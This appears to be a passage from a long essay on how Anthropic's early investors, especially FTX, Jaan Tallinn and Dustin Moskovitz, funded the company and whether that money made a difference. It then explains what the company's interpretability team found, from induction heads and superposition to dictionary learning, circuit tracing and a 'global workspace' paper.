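| Both | 44.5 million | $30 | About $1.34 billion | |

The two batches add up to the 44.5 million shares FTX had bought, which confirms that the often quoted $884 million was the price of only two-thirds of the stake.

FTX had paid $11.23 a share, so the estate sold at 2.7 times the purchase price, a gain of about $836 million in under three years. The buyers were conventional investors. ATIC, which belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi, paid the same $500 million as FTX for little more than a third as many shares. The second-largest buyer in the first sale was Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried used to work, according to Data Center Dynamics. Tallinn hoped his own investment would keep out investors who were indifferent to safety. If Bankman-Fried's investment had ever done so,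 the estate's sale let such investors in.

The proceeds went towards repaying FTX's customers and other creditors. In early 2024 a lawyer for the estate, Andrew Dietderich, told the court that full repayment was within reach but not guaranteed. Axios gave two reasons for this, the Anthropic stake and a rebound in cryptocurrency prices. The $1.34 billion was about 15% of the gap, which Easton had found peaked at $9 billion. Customers probably didn't get all of the money, because bankruptcies are expensive. DailyCoin's *FTX Cashes Out of Anthropic, Rakes in $800M Profit* predicted that the costs would use up a significant part of it.

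### Giving what isn't yours

At the time, many people saw Bankman-Fried's spending on AI as philanthropy. Moskovitz later recalled feeling, when FTX appeared, that the causes he funded were at last getting more than one big donor. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a news summary from soon after the collapse, cites a New York Times count of more than $530 million that FTX had given or promised to over 70 AI-related organisations. Roughly 94% of that total was the $500 million FTX spent on Anthropic shares. The other organisations were given or promised about $30 million between them.

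The case for calling the investment philanthropic rests on motive. Bankman-Fried said he wanted to reduce the risks of AI, and perhaps he meant it. But suppose a man steals $100 and buys a picture from a struggling painter whose work he admires. The police find the picture, sell it for $267 and give the money to the victim. The thief may have had excellent taste and sincerely wanted to help, and the painter did get $100 when she needed it, but most people wouldn't call him a patron of the arts, because he spent none of his own money.

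The customers weren't philanthropists either, because nobody asked them and they didn't agree to give their money. Most had probably never heard of Anthropic. They were something like investors, since they carried the risk of losing even more if Anthropic failed, and the shares' gain helped to repay them.

Under an old legal maxim, people must pay what they owe before they give money away. FTX owed its customers more than it had, so by that standard its $500 million shouldn't count as philanthropy. Safety-motivated investors supplied part of the remaining $204 million, and they seem to have received fair value for it.

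None of this changes what Anthropic could do with the $500 million once it had the money. The research benefited from FTX having bought shares instead of making a grant. FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, had made conventional grants, including $1.25 million to the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that Future Fund grants were subject to clawback after FTX collapsed, meaning that the estate could demand the money back for creditors.

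US bankruptcy law generally protects someone who received a payment in good faith and gave fair value for it. A charity that receives a grant usually gives nothing in return that the estate could sell, but Anthropic had given 44.5 million shares for the $500 million. If Bankman-Fried had paid far more than the shares were worth in order to support the research, the estate might have tried to recover the excess, the only part of the payment that would have resembled a gift.

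## Would the team have existed without these investors?

A funder deserves credit only for the difference her money made, which people who evaluate charities call its additionality. Suppose the donor with $10 million is considering joining a $124 million funding round. If she stays out, another investor may buy the same shares on the same day at the same price, in which case her investment would change only who owns them. But other investors might provide only $6 million of the missing $10 million, and then she would add $4 million. They might provide all of it a year later, and then she would save the company a year. Or they might provide it on time but want a board seat and a product to sell by the end of the year, and then her money would let the company do without both.

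Grantmakers also face the problem that someone else might have funded the work anyway, but safety-motivated investors have more reason to worry about it, because a promising company attracts investors who only want to make money.

The answer also depends on which investors we imagine removing. If Tallinn alone had dropped out of the Series A, Moskovitz could have bought more shares, and vice versa. Each may have been replaceable while the two together were not. The seeding view depends on what would have happened if nobody who feared AI had bought Anthropic shares in 2021 and 2022.

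### Tallinn's testimony against his own importance

A critic thought Anthropic's founders would have had a harder time starting up without Tallinn and Moskovitz, and that the company could have lost much of its support if people worried about AI had turned against it at that stage. Tallinn replied that the founders would "certainly" have had no more trouble raising the money, "perhaps even at a better valuation". He thought that in most scenarios venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start, as they had funded several other companies founded by people from OpenAI.

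Tallinn conceded only that sympathetic investors might have helped with recruitment. The critic then accepted that venture firms would probably have invested a few hundred million dollars anyway, though the only new evidence was Tallinn's word.

Tallinn knows the deal well. He had met Amodei regularly at OpenAI and, as Semafor reports, got in touch as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving. His remark about the valuation also fits what the founders did later. Semafor's *Why hot AI startup Anthropic wanted a lower valuation* describes them as holding the price down in a later round too. But he had a reason to play down his importance, because the critic blamed him for speeding up AI.

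As the round's lead investor, Tallinn would also have known much more about the people who joined it than about those who refused. He would have known about refusals only if the founders had told him, and founders don't usually mention them while raising money.

### What the venture firms said

Anj Midha, another early investor, tells nearly the opposite story. According to 20VC's *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026), 21 of 22 venture firms turned the company down. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder who had helped build OpenAI's language model GPT-3, phoned Midha in 2021, and they approached the 22 firms together, according to 鉅亨網's *Anthropic估值4年暴增380倍*, a Taiwanese news report on Midha's account. Most firms replied that the direction was good but that nothing was proven, and some asked what GPT-3 was. The founders cut their target from $500 million to $100 million, but most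 of the firms still said no.

This account has problems. It merges events spread over at least two years, since it credits Anthropic's rescue both to backers from effective altruism and to Amazon, which first invested in 2023. It values the company at about $1 billion in the first round, but the Estonian press reports $623 million. Midha also has an interest in the number of refusals, because a higher number makes his decision to say yes look shrewder.

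Other people give much the same account, though. Daniela Amodei recalled in Forbes' *Investing Superstar Yasmin Razavi Turned A $75 Million Check* (2026) that in 2021 investors did not see AI as "this supersexy, exciting thing". Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO is a win for venture* reports that some well-known firms balked at how much capital the business needed. Newcomer's *The Story of Anthropic’s Cap Table* adds that for years firms feared the company's unusual structure and its preference for safety over sales. Sequoia, one of the best-known firms, declined to invest at lower valuations and first invested in early 2026, in a round that valued Anthropic at $380 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s US$1.5 trillion debut rewrites venture capital’s playbook*. Stories of early rejection are popular around a stock market listing, and several of these may come from the same few people.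 Even so, they are hard to reconcile with "certainly".

Founders expect rejections, and one yes from 22 firms is enough to fund an ordinary start-up. Anthropic's first round was unusually large, at $124 million, so one willing firm in 2021 would have needed several others to join it. Spark Capital put in $75 million when it led the Series C two years later, and its partner Yasmin Razavi called that the biggest cheque in the firm's history.

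The refusals also weaken the argument that Tallinn got his shares cheaply. If most of the firms the founders asked would not buy at all, there was hardly a market price to compare his with.

Rich individuals, as well as venture firms, could also have replaced the safety-motivated investors. Eric Schmidt bought shares in the same round and explained why in Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025). He said that an investor at that stage has "essentially no data" and has to decide based on the people. He thought Amodei was a brilliant scientist and expected "a very interesting research lab". He did not mention safety. So at least one rich man was willing to fund a research company without being afraid of AI, though he already knew Amodei socially. There were perhaps a few more like him, but filling the round would have taken many.

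### What similar companies raised

Another way to test Tallinn's claim is to look at how much venture investors put into young AI companies before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and funding became much easier to raise. The table lists five funding rounds from before then, with the dates and amounts that the companies or the press reported at the time.

| Company | Date | Amount | Main backers |
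|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | September 2021 | $40 million | Index Ventures |
| Cohere | February 2022 | $125 million | Tiger Global |
| Adept | April 2022 | $65 million | Greylock, Addition |
| Inflection | May 2022 | $225 million | Greylock and others |
| Stability AI | October 2022 | $101 million | Coatue, Lightspeed |

Cohere sells language models to businesses. Adept was building software that would operate other programs for its user, and its chief executive, David Luan, had been a vice president at OpenAI. Inflection was making a chatbot. Its founders included Reid Hoffman, a partner at Greylock, so its first round is weak evidence of how founders without investor ties would have fared. Stability AI raised its money after its image generator, Stable Diffusion, had become popular.

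For the Series A, the table partly supports Tallinn. Cohere raised almost exactly the same amount from an ordinary investor nine months later, and Inflection raised nearly twice as much after a year. But the only round in the table from 2021 was a third the size of Anthropic's, and Adept, the closest match for the OpenAI offshoots he had in mind, raised about half as much as Anthropic a year later. The table also leaves out every company that sought funding and got none.

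Anthropic's founders had a better record than most of these people, since they had built GPT-3. Without safety-motivated investors, they would probably have raised something like $50 million in 2021 and more in 2022, which would have been enough for the company to exist. Interpretability research on small models is cheap, so Olah could probably have started when he did, but with fewer colleagues.

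### The Series B was harder to replace

The five rounds in the table total $556 million. Anthropic raised $580 million in its Series B, more than these four companies together raised in the two years before ChatGPT. FTX's investment in that round was more than twice the largest round in the table.

虎嗅网's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, puts Anthropic's staff at about 40 when FTX invested. FTX's $500 million came to about $12.5 million per employee, far more than salaries would require, so the money was mostly useful for buying computing power. According to Midha, the founders had first hoped to raise that same amount and failed.

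The price FTX paid also suggests that it would have been hard to replace. Big Technology reports that FTX's $500 million bought 13.56% of Anthropic, which implies a value of $3.69 billion for the whole company. In March 2023, the journalist Clark (2023) reported in *OpenAI Rival Anthropic Raises Funding at $4.1 Billion Valuation* that Google had since put in $400 million and that Spark was investing at a value of $4.1 billion, not counting Spark's own money. Adding Google's $400 million to $3.69 billion gives $4.09 billion, so Spark seems to have paid about the same price as FTX had 17 months earlier, even though ChatGPT had since shown that language models could find customers. This arithmetic is rough, because Google may have received its shares on other terms. Late 2021 was also the top of a boom, when investors overpaid for many things, but it is still difficult to imagine many venture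 firms investing at FTX's price in October 2021.

Amodei's own behaviour is perhaps the best evidence. He told Big Technology that he had seen enough red flags in Bankman-Fried to keep him off the board and give him non-voting shares. If the founders had had an equally large offer from someone they trusted, they would probably have taken it. One could reply that they may have wanted a passive investor with $500 million, and that a venture firm would have insisted on votes. Either way, they could not have raised the same money on the same terms elsewhere.

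A large technology company is the most likely substitute. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, before OpenAI sold much, and Google invested in Anthropic in early 2023. But by then ChatGPT had given Google a competitor to fear, which it did not have in 2021. An earlier deal would also have left Anthropic dependent on one supplier of computing when it had less bargaining power. In 2023 Anthropic's managers told the reporter Kevin Roose that their long-term plan was to play Google and Amazon off against each other.

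Roose also says, in NPR's *Machine Gods* (2026), that Anthropic was close to collapse after Bankman-Fried's arrest. He doesn't explain whether the cause was a shortage of cash or the scandal. If it was cash, Anthropic would have got into difficulty much sooner had it raised only the Series A.

The early money that was hardest to replace came from FTX. Others could more easily have replaced the money from safety-motivated investors who spent their own.

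### Where Olah's group could have gone

Olah and the other founders left OpenAI in December 2020, five months before the Series A, so a failed funding round would not have kept them there. They had fallen out with its leaders over when to release models, how to deploy them and how the company presented itself. Jack Clark, one of the founders, told Big Technology that they spent half their time trying to convince other people of their views. There is no sign in that account that OpenAI had underfunded interpretability.

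Amodei could hardly have returned to OpenAI, since he now says a company's leaders have to be honest people with sincere motives. Returning would have been easier for Olah, who could also have gone back to Google, which he had left on good terms. A nonprofit was possible too, but the grants available in 2021 would have paid for little of his work on large models.

OpenAI gives some idea of what interpretability at a leading company looked like without him. Nick Cammarata and Gabriel Goh, who had both worked on the Circuits articles, stayed. After the article on CLIP in March 2021, OpenAI seems to have published little on interpretability for about two years. Then, in May 2023, its researchers had GPT-4 write a short explanation of what each neuron in GPT-2 XL responds to. They scored each explanation by how well GPT-4, given only that explanation, could predict how strongly the neuron would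 fire on various texts, and most explanations scored badly.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, and automated interpretability was part of the plan. Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI broke it up, but the company's interpretability work continued. In June 2024 OpenAI researchers published 16 million features from GPT-4, found with the same kind of dictionary learning that Anthropic had applied to Claude 3 Sonnet a few weeks earlier. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI trained small language models in which most of the weights are zero, to make the circuits easier to read.

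OpenAI's record is respectable, despite a long gap and one upheaval. But it probably overstates what OpenAI would have done without Anthropic, because its researchers could read everything Olah's new team published. Google DeepMind's work has the same problem, since Neel Nanda, who came to lead its mechanistic interpretability team, had earlier worked under Olah at Anthropic.

If Anthropic had never started, Olah would most likely have run a smaller group inside Google or OpenAI. The group would have had to compete with product teams for computing power and, judging by OpenAI's record, might not have lasted, but the research would have continued.

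### A venture-funded Anthropic

Anthropic might instead have started with venture money and given interpretability a smaller share of it. Investors could have caused this without ever mentioning the research. A company that must raise money again in 18 months has to impress its next investors, and a growing list of customers does that better than a circuit found in a small model.

When Roose visited Anthropic in the spring of 2023, it had about 150 employees, with one or perhaps two people on the business team. A man on that team told him that "we need to make the money so they can do the work", meaning the researchers. Roose wrote in his notes that he did not know why anyone would invest in such a company, a remark NPR broadcast as a joke at his expense. He had described fairly well what a venture firm would have wanted to change in 2021.

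None of the four companies in the table became known for interpretability, but this is weak evidence about their investors because none of the companies had Olah. He was also unusually well protected at Anthropic, for reasons unrelated to Tallinn. Every co-founder had the same amount of equity, so he owned as much of the company as its chief executive did.

Venture firms have since supplied a large part of Anthropic's money, and Razavi joined the board, yet the team has continued. When four investment firms led a $65 billion round in May 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed "safety and interpretability research" first among the things it would pay for. But by then investors were competing to get in. Menlo Ventures had bought shares in early 2023 even though, as Mint reports, Anthropic was too young for one of its funds and too expensive for the other. Investors that eager to buy accept the company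 as it is, whereas a firm that was one of very few willing to buy in 2021 could have asked for changes.

A different risk is that a larger company would have hired away the team, as happened at Inflection and Adept. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, and Amazon hired Adept's founders and part of its team three months later. Inflection had raised another $1.3 billion before then, so ample funding doesn't always prevent this. Still, an Anthropic that started with $50 million might have lost its staff in the same way, and Olah's group might now be working for Amazon.

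### Putting numbers on the credit

The investors' credit can be calculated as the team's output with their money minus its expected output without that money. If the team's actual output is 100 and the team had a 0.9 probability of existing anyway, its expected output without the investors is 90 and their credit is 10. If the probability was 0.5, their credit is 50.

These cases treat the team as either existing in full or not at all, but the more likely alternatives lie in between. The table adds some of them. All the numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

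| What happens without the investors | Expected output | Investors' credit |
|---|---|---|
| Same team with probability 0.9, otherwise nothing | 90 | 10 |
| Same team with probability 0.5, otherwise nothing | 50 | 50 |
| A team half the size, for certain, with half the output | 50 | 50 |
| Same team 0.5, half-size team 0.4, nothing 0.1 | 70 | 30 |
| Same team 0.5, otherwise a group at Google with an output of 40 | 70 | 30 |

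In the third row, the team would have existed without these investors, but they still get as much credit as in the second. So Tallinn could be right that Anthropic would have found other money, and he could still have made a large difference if that money had come with conditions that halved the team. But a team's size is a poor guide to its output. Olah would presumably have kept his best people and ideas, so half the team might have produced 70, which lowers the credit to 30.

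The last row matters because it is nearly always wrong to assume that the researchers would otherwise have done nothing. Good researchers who lose one employer find another, and the value of the work they would have done there should be subtracted from the investors' credit.

For the Series A, a reader who believes Tallinn would use roughly the first row, and one who believes Midha roughly the fourth. The refusals and the sizes of the other rounds support Midha's account, but not strongly enough to justify 50. The credit is higher for the Series B, and about six-sevenths of it is due to FTX's money.

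These credits don't add up to 100. If the team could not have existed without Olah, he has a claim to all the credit, and the investors' 30 doesn't reduce his share. The figure is useful only to someone deciding whether to provide money, because it shows how much would be lost if she didn't.

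## How much of the early money reached interpretability, and what it produced

Of the $704 million in early funding, something like $10 million may have gone to the interpretability team in its first two years. The team probably had no more than about ten members until the end of 2022. It grew much larger only after Google, Spark Capital and Amazon had invested in Anthropic. But the larger team built on papers the small team had written, so headcount alone is a poor measure of what the early money produced.

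### The size of the team

Anthropic doesn't regularly publish the size of its interpretability team. The most useful figure is from April 2024, when Anthropic (2024) told people considering a career in the field that the team had 17 members. The team had hired ten people during 2023 and had kept hiring since, so at most seven of the 17 can have been there at the end of 2022. The team may have had nine or ten members at that point, because this count leaves out anyone who left before April 2024.

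The papers' author lists can overstate the size of the team. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the team's first big paper, came out in December 2021 with about 25 authors, including Dario Amodei and several other founders. Anthropic was crediting people across the company, including those who had built its models and tools. The paper lists only three core research contributors, Nelson Elhage, Neel Nanda and Catherine Olsson, who worked with Olah, which suggests a team of about four.

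The table shows these clues alongside Anthropic's total staff. The 2022 staff figure comes from Anthropic. The 2024 and 2026 figures come from the company's prospectus, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026), and the 2025 figure comes from Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026).

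| Date | Interpretability team | All staff |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | About 4 core researchers | Not published |
| April 2022 | Perhaps 5 to 7 | About 40 |
| End of 2022 | About 7, or a few more | Not published |
| June 2024 | 18 | Not published |
| End of 2024 | Up to 25, if it filled its vacancies | About 940 |
| March 2025 | About 27 authors on a main paper | Not published |
| End of 2025 | Not published | About 2,300 |
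| July to September 2026 | 16 authors on a main paper | 5,300 |

The June 2024 figure and the vacancies come from Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024), a recruitment post seeking at least five senior engineers and two managers. An undated job advert, General Catalyst's *Research Manager, Interpretability*, describes three subteams. The July 2026 figure is a minimum, because a paper may not list everyone on the team.

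Anthropic hired more interpretability researchers, but it hired other people much faster. The interpretability team made up perhaps 13% to 18% of the company in April 2022 and between 2% and 3% by the end of 2024. If its share had stayed at 13%, it would have had nearly 700 people by September 2026, and nothing suggests it was close to that size.

Anthropic's interpretability team estimated in April 2024 that there were perhaps 50 full-time jobs in mechanistic interpretability anywhere, so its 17 people would have held about a third of them.

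### What the first two years cost

Anthropic has not published the team's budget either. The estimate below covers 2021 and 2022. Every number above the totals is an assumption that readers can replace with their own.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average team size | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Person-years of work | 8 | 10 | 16 |
| Cost of one person-year | $300,000 | $500,000 | $800,000 |
| Staff cost | $2.4 million | $5 million | $12.8 million |
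| Computing, as a multiple of staff cost | 0.25 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | $3 million | $10 million | $51 million |
| Share of early capital | 0.4% | 1.4% | 7.3% |

The team stays at four people throughout in the low case and grows to about ten by the end of 2022 in the high case. The cost of a person-year includes salary, benefits and office space. It excludes employees' shares, which diluted the investors' stakes but cost the company no cash.

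The cost of computing is the least certain item. Anthropic has said that the team's early papers needed "relatively little engineering", and several were about networks small enough to train very cheaply, which supports the low or middle case. The high case includes part of the cost of training the larger models the team examined, although Anthropic would probably have trained many of those anyway.

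If Anthropic divided each investor's money in the same proportions, about $140,000 of a $10 million share purchase would have reached interpretability on the middle estimate, with a range of $43,000 to $730,000. That is a very poor rate for a donor who cares mainly about interpretability, though she would also own the shares.

The middle estimate still exceeds the $3.8 million in interpretability grants on Open Philanthropy's incomplete list, while the low estimate falls slightly short of it. If some of the early capital lasted through 2023, when the team grew from about seven people to about 17, that year would add about $12 million under the middle assumptions, bringing the total to $22 million, or 3% of the early capital.

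Costs rose steeply afterwards. In 2024 the team had between 18 and 25 people. If each person cost $500,000 to $1 million, and computing cost one to five times as much as staff, the team cost between $18 million and $150 million that year, or 0.5% to 4.5% of Anthropic's operating costs. The range is wide because work on a commercial model can use almost any amount of computing.

Even a rough estimate of interpretability's spending in 2026 would be guesswork, because Anthropic runs its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates from the prospectus that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion of computing in the first half of the year. If interpretability used 1% of that, it used $59 million in six months, more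 than the high estimate for the team's first two years.

Headcount has also become a worse guide because a researcher in 2026 may direct many AI agents at once, which a count of researchers leaves out. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai, 2026) reports that since April 2026, employees' monthly use of Claude, valued at customer prices, has exceeded the company's monthly spending on staff, excluding shares. Customers pay about seven times what it costs to serve them, so this use costs Anthropic much less.

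### Who was paying at the time

Anthropic pools its investors' money. When a company holds $124 million from one group of investors and $500 million from another and spends $10 million on a research team, there is no fact about which group's money it spent. The accounting that prosecutors used against FTX doesn't help here, because either group of Anthropic's investors could have paid for the whole interpretability team several times over, so the minimum that must have come from each is zero.

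The one exception is the period before FTX invested in October 2021, when Anthropic had only the Series A and whatever the founders had put in themselves. After that, the dates show only which money was available.

| Period | Main outside money | Revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2022 | The early capital, $704 million | No product on sale | Not published |
| 2023–2024 | Google, Spark Capital and other investors, with up to $8 billion from Amazon | $41 million, then $386 million | $2.98 billion in 2024 |
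| 2025 to September 2026 | Four rounds worth $111.5 billion | $4.59 billion in 2025, then $33 billion in nine months | $8.06 billion in 2025, then $1.26 billion in nine months |

The annual figures and the operating loss for the first half of 2026 come from Financial Express, and the amounts invested come from its history of the company's funding. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) gives the revenue for nine months of 2026, and Sacra, an investment research firm, gives the operating loss for July to September.

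In the middle period, customers covered little of Anthropic's costs. The company began selling Claude in March 2023 and took in $41 million that year, which would have paid for an interpretability team but not for the models it studied. Investors who had never said they were worried about AI covered much of the shortfall.

Customers gradually took over from investors in funding Anthropic. In 2025 the company spent $7.3 billion on computing alone, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, against revenue of $4.59 billion. It made its first operating profit, $974 million, in April to June 2026. It lost $567 million the following quarter, but Sacra notes that this includes about $2 billion for matching employees' charitable gifts. Without the matching, it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion.

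Anthropic reported a loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains that $72.4 billion of it came mainly from notes that investors could exchange for shares. As Anthropic's value rose, the notes became worth more to their holders, and accounting rules record that increase as a loss to the company, even though the company paid out no cash. The loss therefore has almost nothing to do with who paid for research.

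Zvi Mowshowitz points out that by June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion. It had used only a net $9.4 billion of its investors' money since its founding. The capital raised in 2021 and 2022 equals about 7.5% of that $9.4 billion, so the early investors mattered much more than their small share of the total raised suggests.

### What the small team found

Anthropic's interpretability team publishes on a website called the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which lists four research papers from before 2023. Olah's group had earlier published in the journal Distill, which had since stopped taking articles.

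Most language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through alternating attention and MLP layers. Attention layers move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and MLP layers process the information at each token separately. Each attention layer contains several heads, and each head can learn to attend to something different.

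*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage and colleagues, studies transformers with no MLP layers and at most two attention layers. With no attention layers, a transformer can predict the next word only from the current one. Adding one attention layer lets it also use an earlier word, and the researchers could read what this one-layer model had learned directly from its weights.

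They found a strange error this way. A network that learns "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" also raises the odds of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". One part of the attention head directs attention from both "in" and "at" back to "keep", and a separate part makes "keep" raise the odds of both "mind" and "bay", so the head can't match "in" with "mind" and "at" with "bay". The finding is small, but few people in 2021 could have explained an error in a language model so exactly.

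With two layers, a head can use the output of a head in the layer below. This produces the induction head, which predicts B after A if B followed A earlier in the text. The lower head marks each token with the one before it, and the upper head finds a token marked with the current one and copies it. A model can then complete an invented surname on its second appearance, even though the name was never in its training data.

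Olsson, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues followed this up in March 2022 with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Language models predict later parts of a text better than earlier ones, and the researchers suspected that induction heads were the main reason. They compared each model's errors at the 500th token with those at the 50th, in 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters. In a short stretch early in training, induction heads formed and the models became much better at using earlier text. Models with only one layer, which can't form induction heads, showed no such jump.

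In small models without MLP layers, the team could switch off the induction heads and watch in-context learning disappear. In large models, its evidence was mostly that the two appeared at about the same time during training. Later work has narrowed the claim somewhat. In 2025, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared induction heads with heads that represent a task as a whole in 12 language models. They found that models rely more on the second kind when they learn a new task from a few examples, especially if the model is large. Many of those heads had started out as induction heads during training, so induction heads still seem to be part of the explanation.

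The framework's main limitation was that it left out MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of the parameters in an ordinary transformer. Neurons in those layers tend to respond to several unrelated things. In June 2022 the team tried to fix this by replacing the formula that determines when a neuron fires, and more of the neurons then matched something a person could name. The largest model it trained this way had roughly 50 billion parameters. But the method requires training a new model, so it doesn't help with existing ones.

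### Superposition, worked through

*Toy Models of Superposition*, by Elhage, Hume, Olsson and colleagues (September 2022), proposed that neurons are hard to read because a network can store more features than it has neurons, provided that few features are active at once. A made-up network with two neurons is enough to show how this works, and all the later dictionary learning rests on the idea.

Suppose the network has to keep track of three topics: cats, tax and snow. With two neurons it could give one to cats and one to tax and forget about snow. Or it could give each topic its own combination of both neurons, so that the three combinations point in directions 120 degrees apart, like the spokes of a three-spoked wheel:

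- cats are (1, 0)
- tax is (−0.5, 0.87)
- snow is (−0.5, −0.87)

The network calculates how strongly a topic is present by multiplying each neuron's value by the matching number in that topic's combination, adding the products, and replacing any negative total with zero. When a text mentions two topics, the network stores the sum of their combinations.

| Topics in the text | Stored in the two neurons | Reading for cats | Reading for tax | Reading for snow |
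|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tax | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Snow | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cats and tax | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are perfect when a text mentions only one topic. They come out at half strength when it mentions two, and the topics cancel out completely when it mentions all three. The trick is therefore worthwhile only if topics rarely occur together. If each of the three topics independently appears in 1% of texts, only about 1% of the texts that mention any of them mention more than one. If each appears in half of all texts, that share rises to 57%, and the network would do better to drop a topic.

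Neither neuron makes sense on its own. The first is nonzero for all three topics, so a researcher who studied it alone would conclude that it mixes cats, tax and snow.

The team trained real networks of about this size to store five features in two numbers. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

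These were toy networks, and the team did not show that a large language model stores its features as neatly. Some features need more than one direction. In 2024 Joshua Engels, Wes Gurnee and colleagues found that several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which needs at least two dimensions. In October 2026 Cammarata claimed that most neurons have one main meaning, which more directly challenges the view that superposition makes single neurons unreadable.

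### Dictionary learning after the new money

The toy example also suggests a solution. If a researcher records the two neurons' values over thousands of texts and plots them, most of the points lie on three lines running out from the centre. She can find these lines without knowing in advance that they stand for cats, tax and snow. Dictionary learning does the same with hundreds or thousands of neurons, which are too many to plot.

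In *Towards Monosemanticity* (October 2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues did this with a sparse autoencoder. This second, simpler network is trained to rebuild the first network's activations from a much longer list of features, with a penalty for using many at once. They applied it to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Their main dictionary had 4,096 features, eight for every neuron, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

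They also found that the number of features depends on the size of the dictionary. A small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. A larger one had three: one for the letters, one for the digits, and one for strings that decode to readable text. It is therefore unclear whether a network has a definite number of features.

Anthropic says that all the training data for a sparse autoencoder at first fitted on one GPU, the kind of chip that AI developers use for training. By the time of *Towards Monosemanticity*, there were 100 terabytes of data, and shuffling it into random order took days. The team had to build a system in which many machines each shuffle part of the data and pass it on. The team had avoided such spending until then because many research ideas fail and it wanted to see results first.

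*Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and found the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The team trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the model's activations at the layer studied.

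The figure of 34 million features, the largest reported, slightly overstates the result, because about 65% of the features in that dictionary never fired in a large sample of text, leaving about 12 million that did. The dictionary also had gaps. Claude could name every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them. Amodei wrote a year later that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

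### Circuits and the workspace

By 2025 the team could list features in a commercial model but mostly couldn't show how one led to another. Two papers that March addressed this problem: *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers replaced the MLP layers with a substitute made of 30 million features. Each feature could feed into any later layer, so the researchers could work out how much it contributed to later features and draw the result as a graph.

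When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. To test this, they replaced the Texas features with those for California, and the model answered Sacramento. In a rhyming poem, features for the rhyme word became active before the model started the line ending in that word. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path for the rough size of the answer and another for its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the standard school method of carrying the one, so looking inside the model showed the researchers a process that its own explanation left out.

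The method gave the team a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also took the attention layers' behaviour as given, so it showed what happened to information at each token but not why the model attended to particular tokens. The 2021 framework helped explain attention but not the processing at each token, and four years later nobody had fully combined the two approaches.

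In the most recent of the main papers, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of a model's activity that it can put into words. Their tool is the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. The lens measures how an internal activation affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts (Bownds, 2026, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*). If nudging the activations in some direction makes the model more likely to say "France" later, whatever the text is about, that direction stands for France. The lens therefore links each direction to a word from the start, whereas researchers using dictionary learning first find a pattern and then have to work out what it means.

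The team calls the set of these directions the J-space. Its contents account for only a small part of the model's activity, but the model can report them, keep them active when asked and use them in reasoning steps it doesn't write out. When "France" is active there, the model can use it to work out the country's capital, currency or continent. According to *A global emergent workspace in language models (J-space)*, a repost of Anthropic's summary, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts when the researchers blocked the J-space, but it lost its "higher-order cognitive functions".

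The name comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that people are conscious of the small part of their brain's activity that is available to all its other parts. Dehaene and Naccache, the neuroscientists who developed one version of that theory, commented on the paper in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They had discussed drafts with Jack Lindsey, one of the paper's authors, and Anthropic's team added results partly in response to their questions. This is more outside scrutiny than most company research gets before publication. But the two neuroscientists have an interest in seeing their theory confirmed in a new setting. Groups without that interest would need to study other companies' models to settle how general the finding is.

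### What the dates imply

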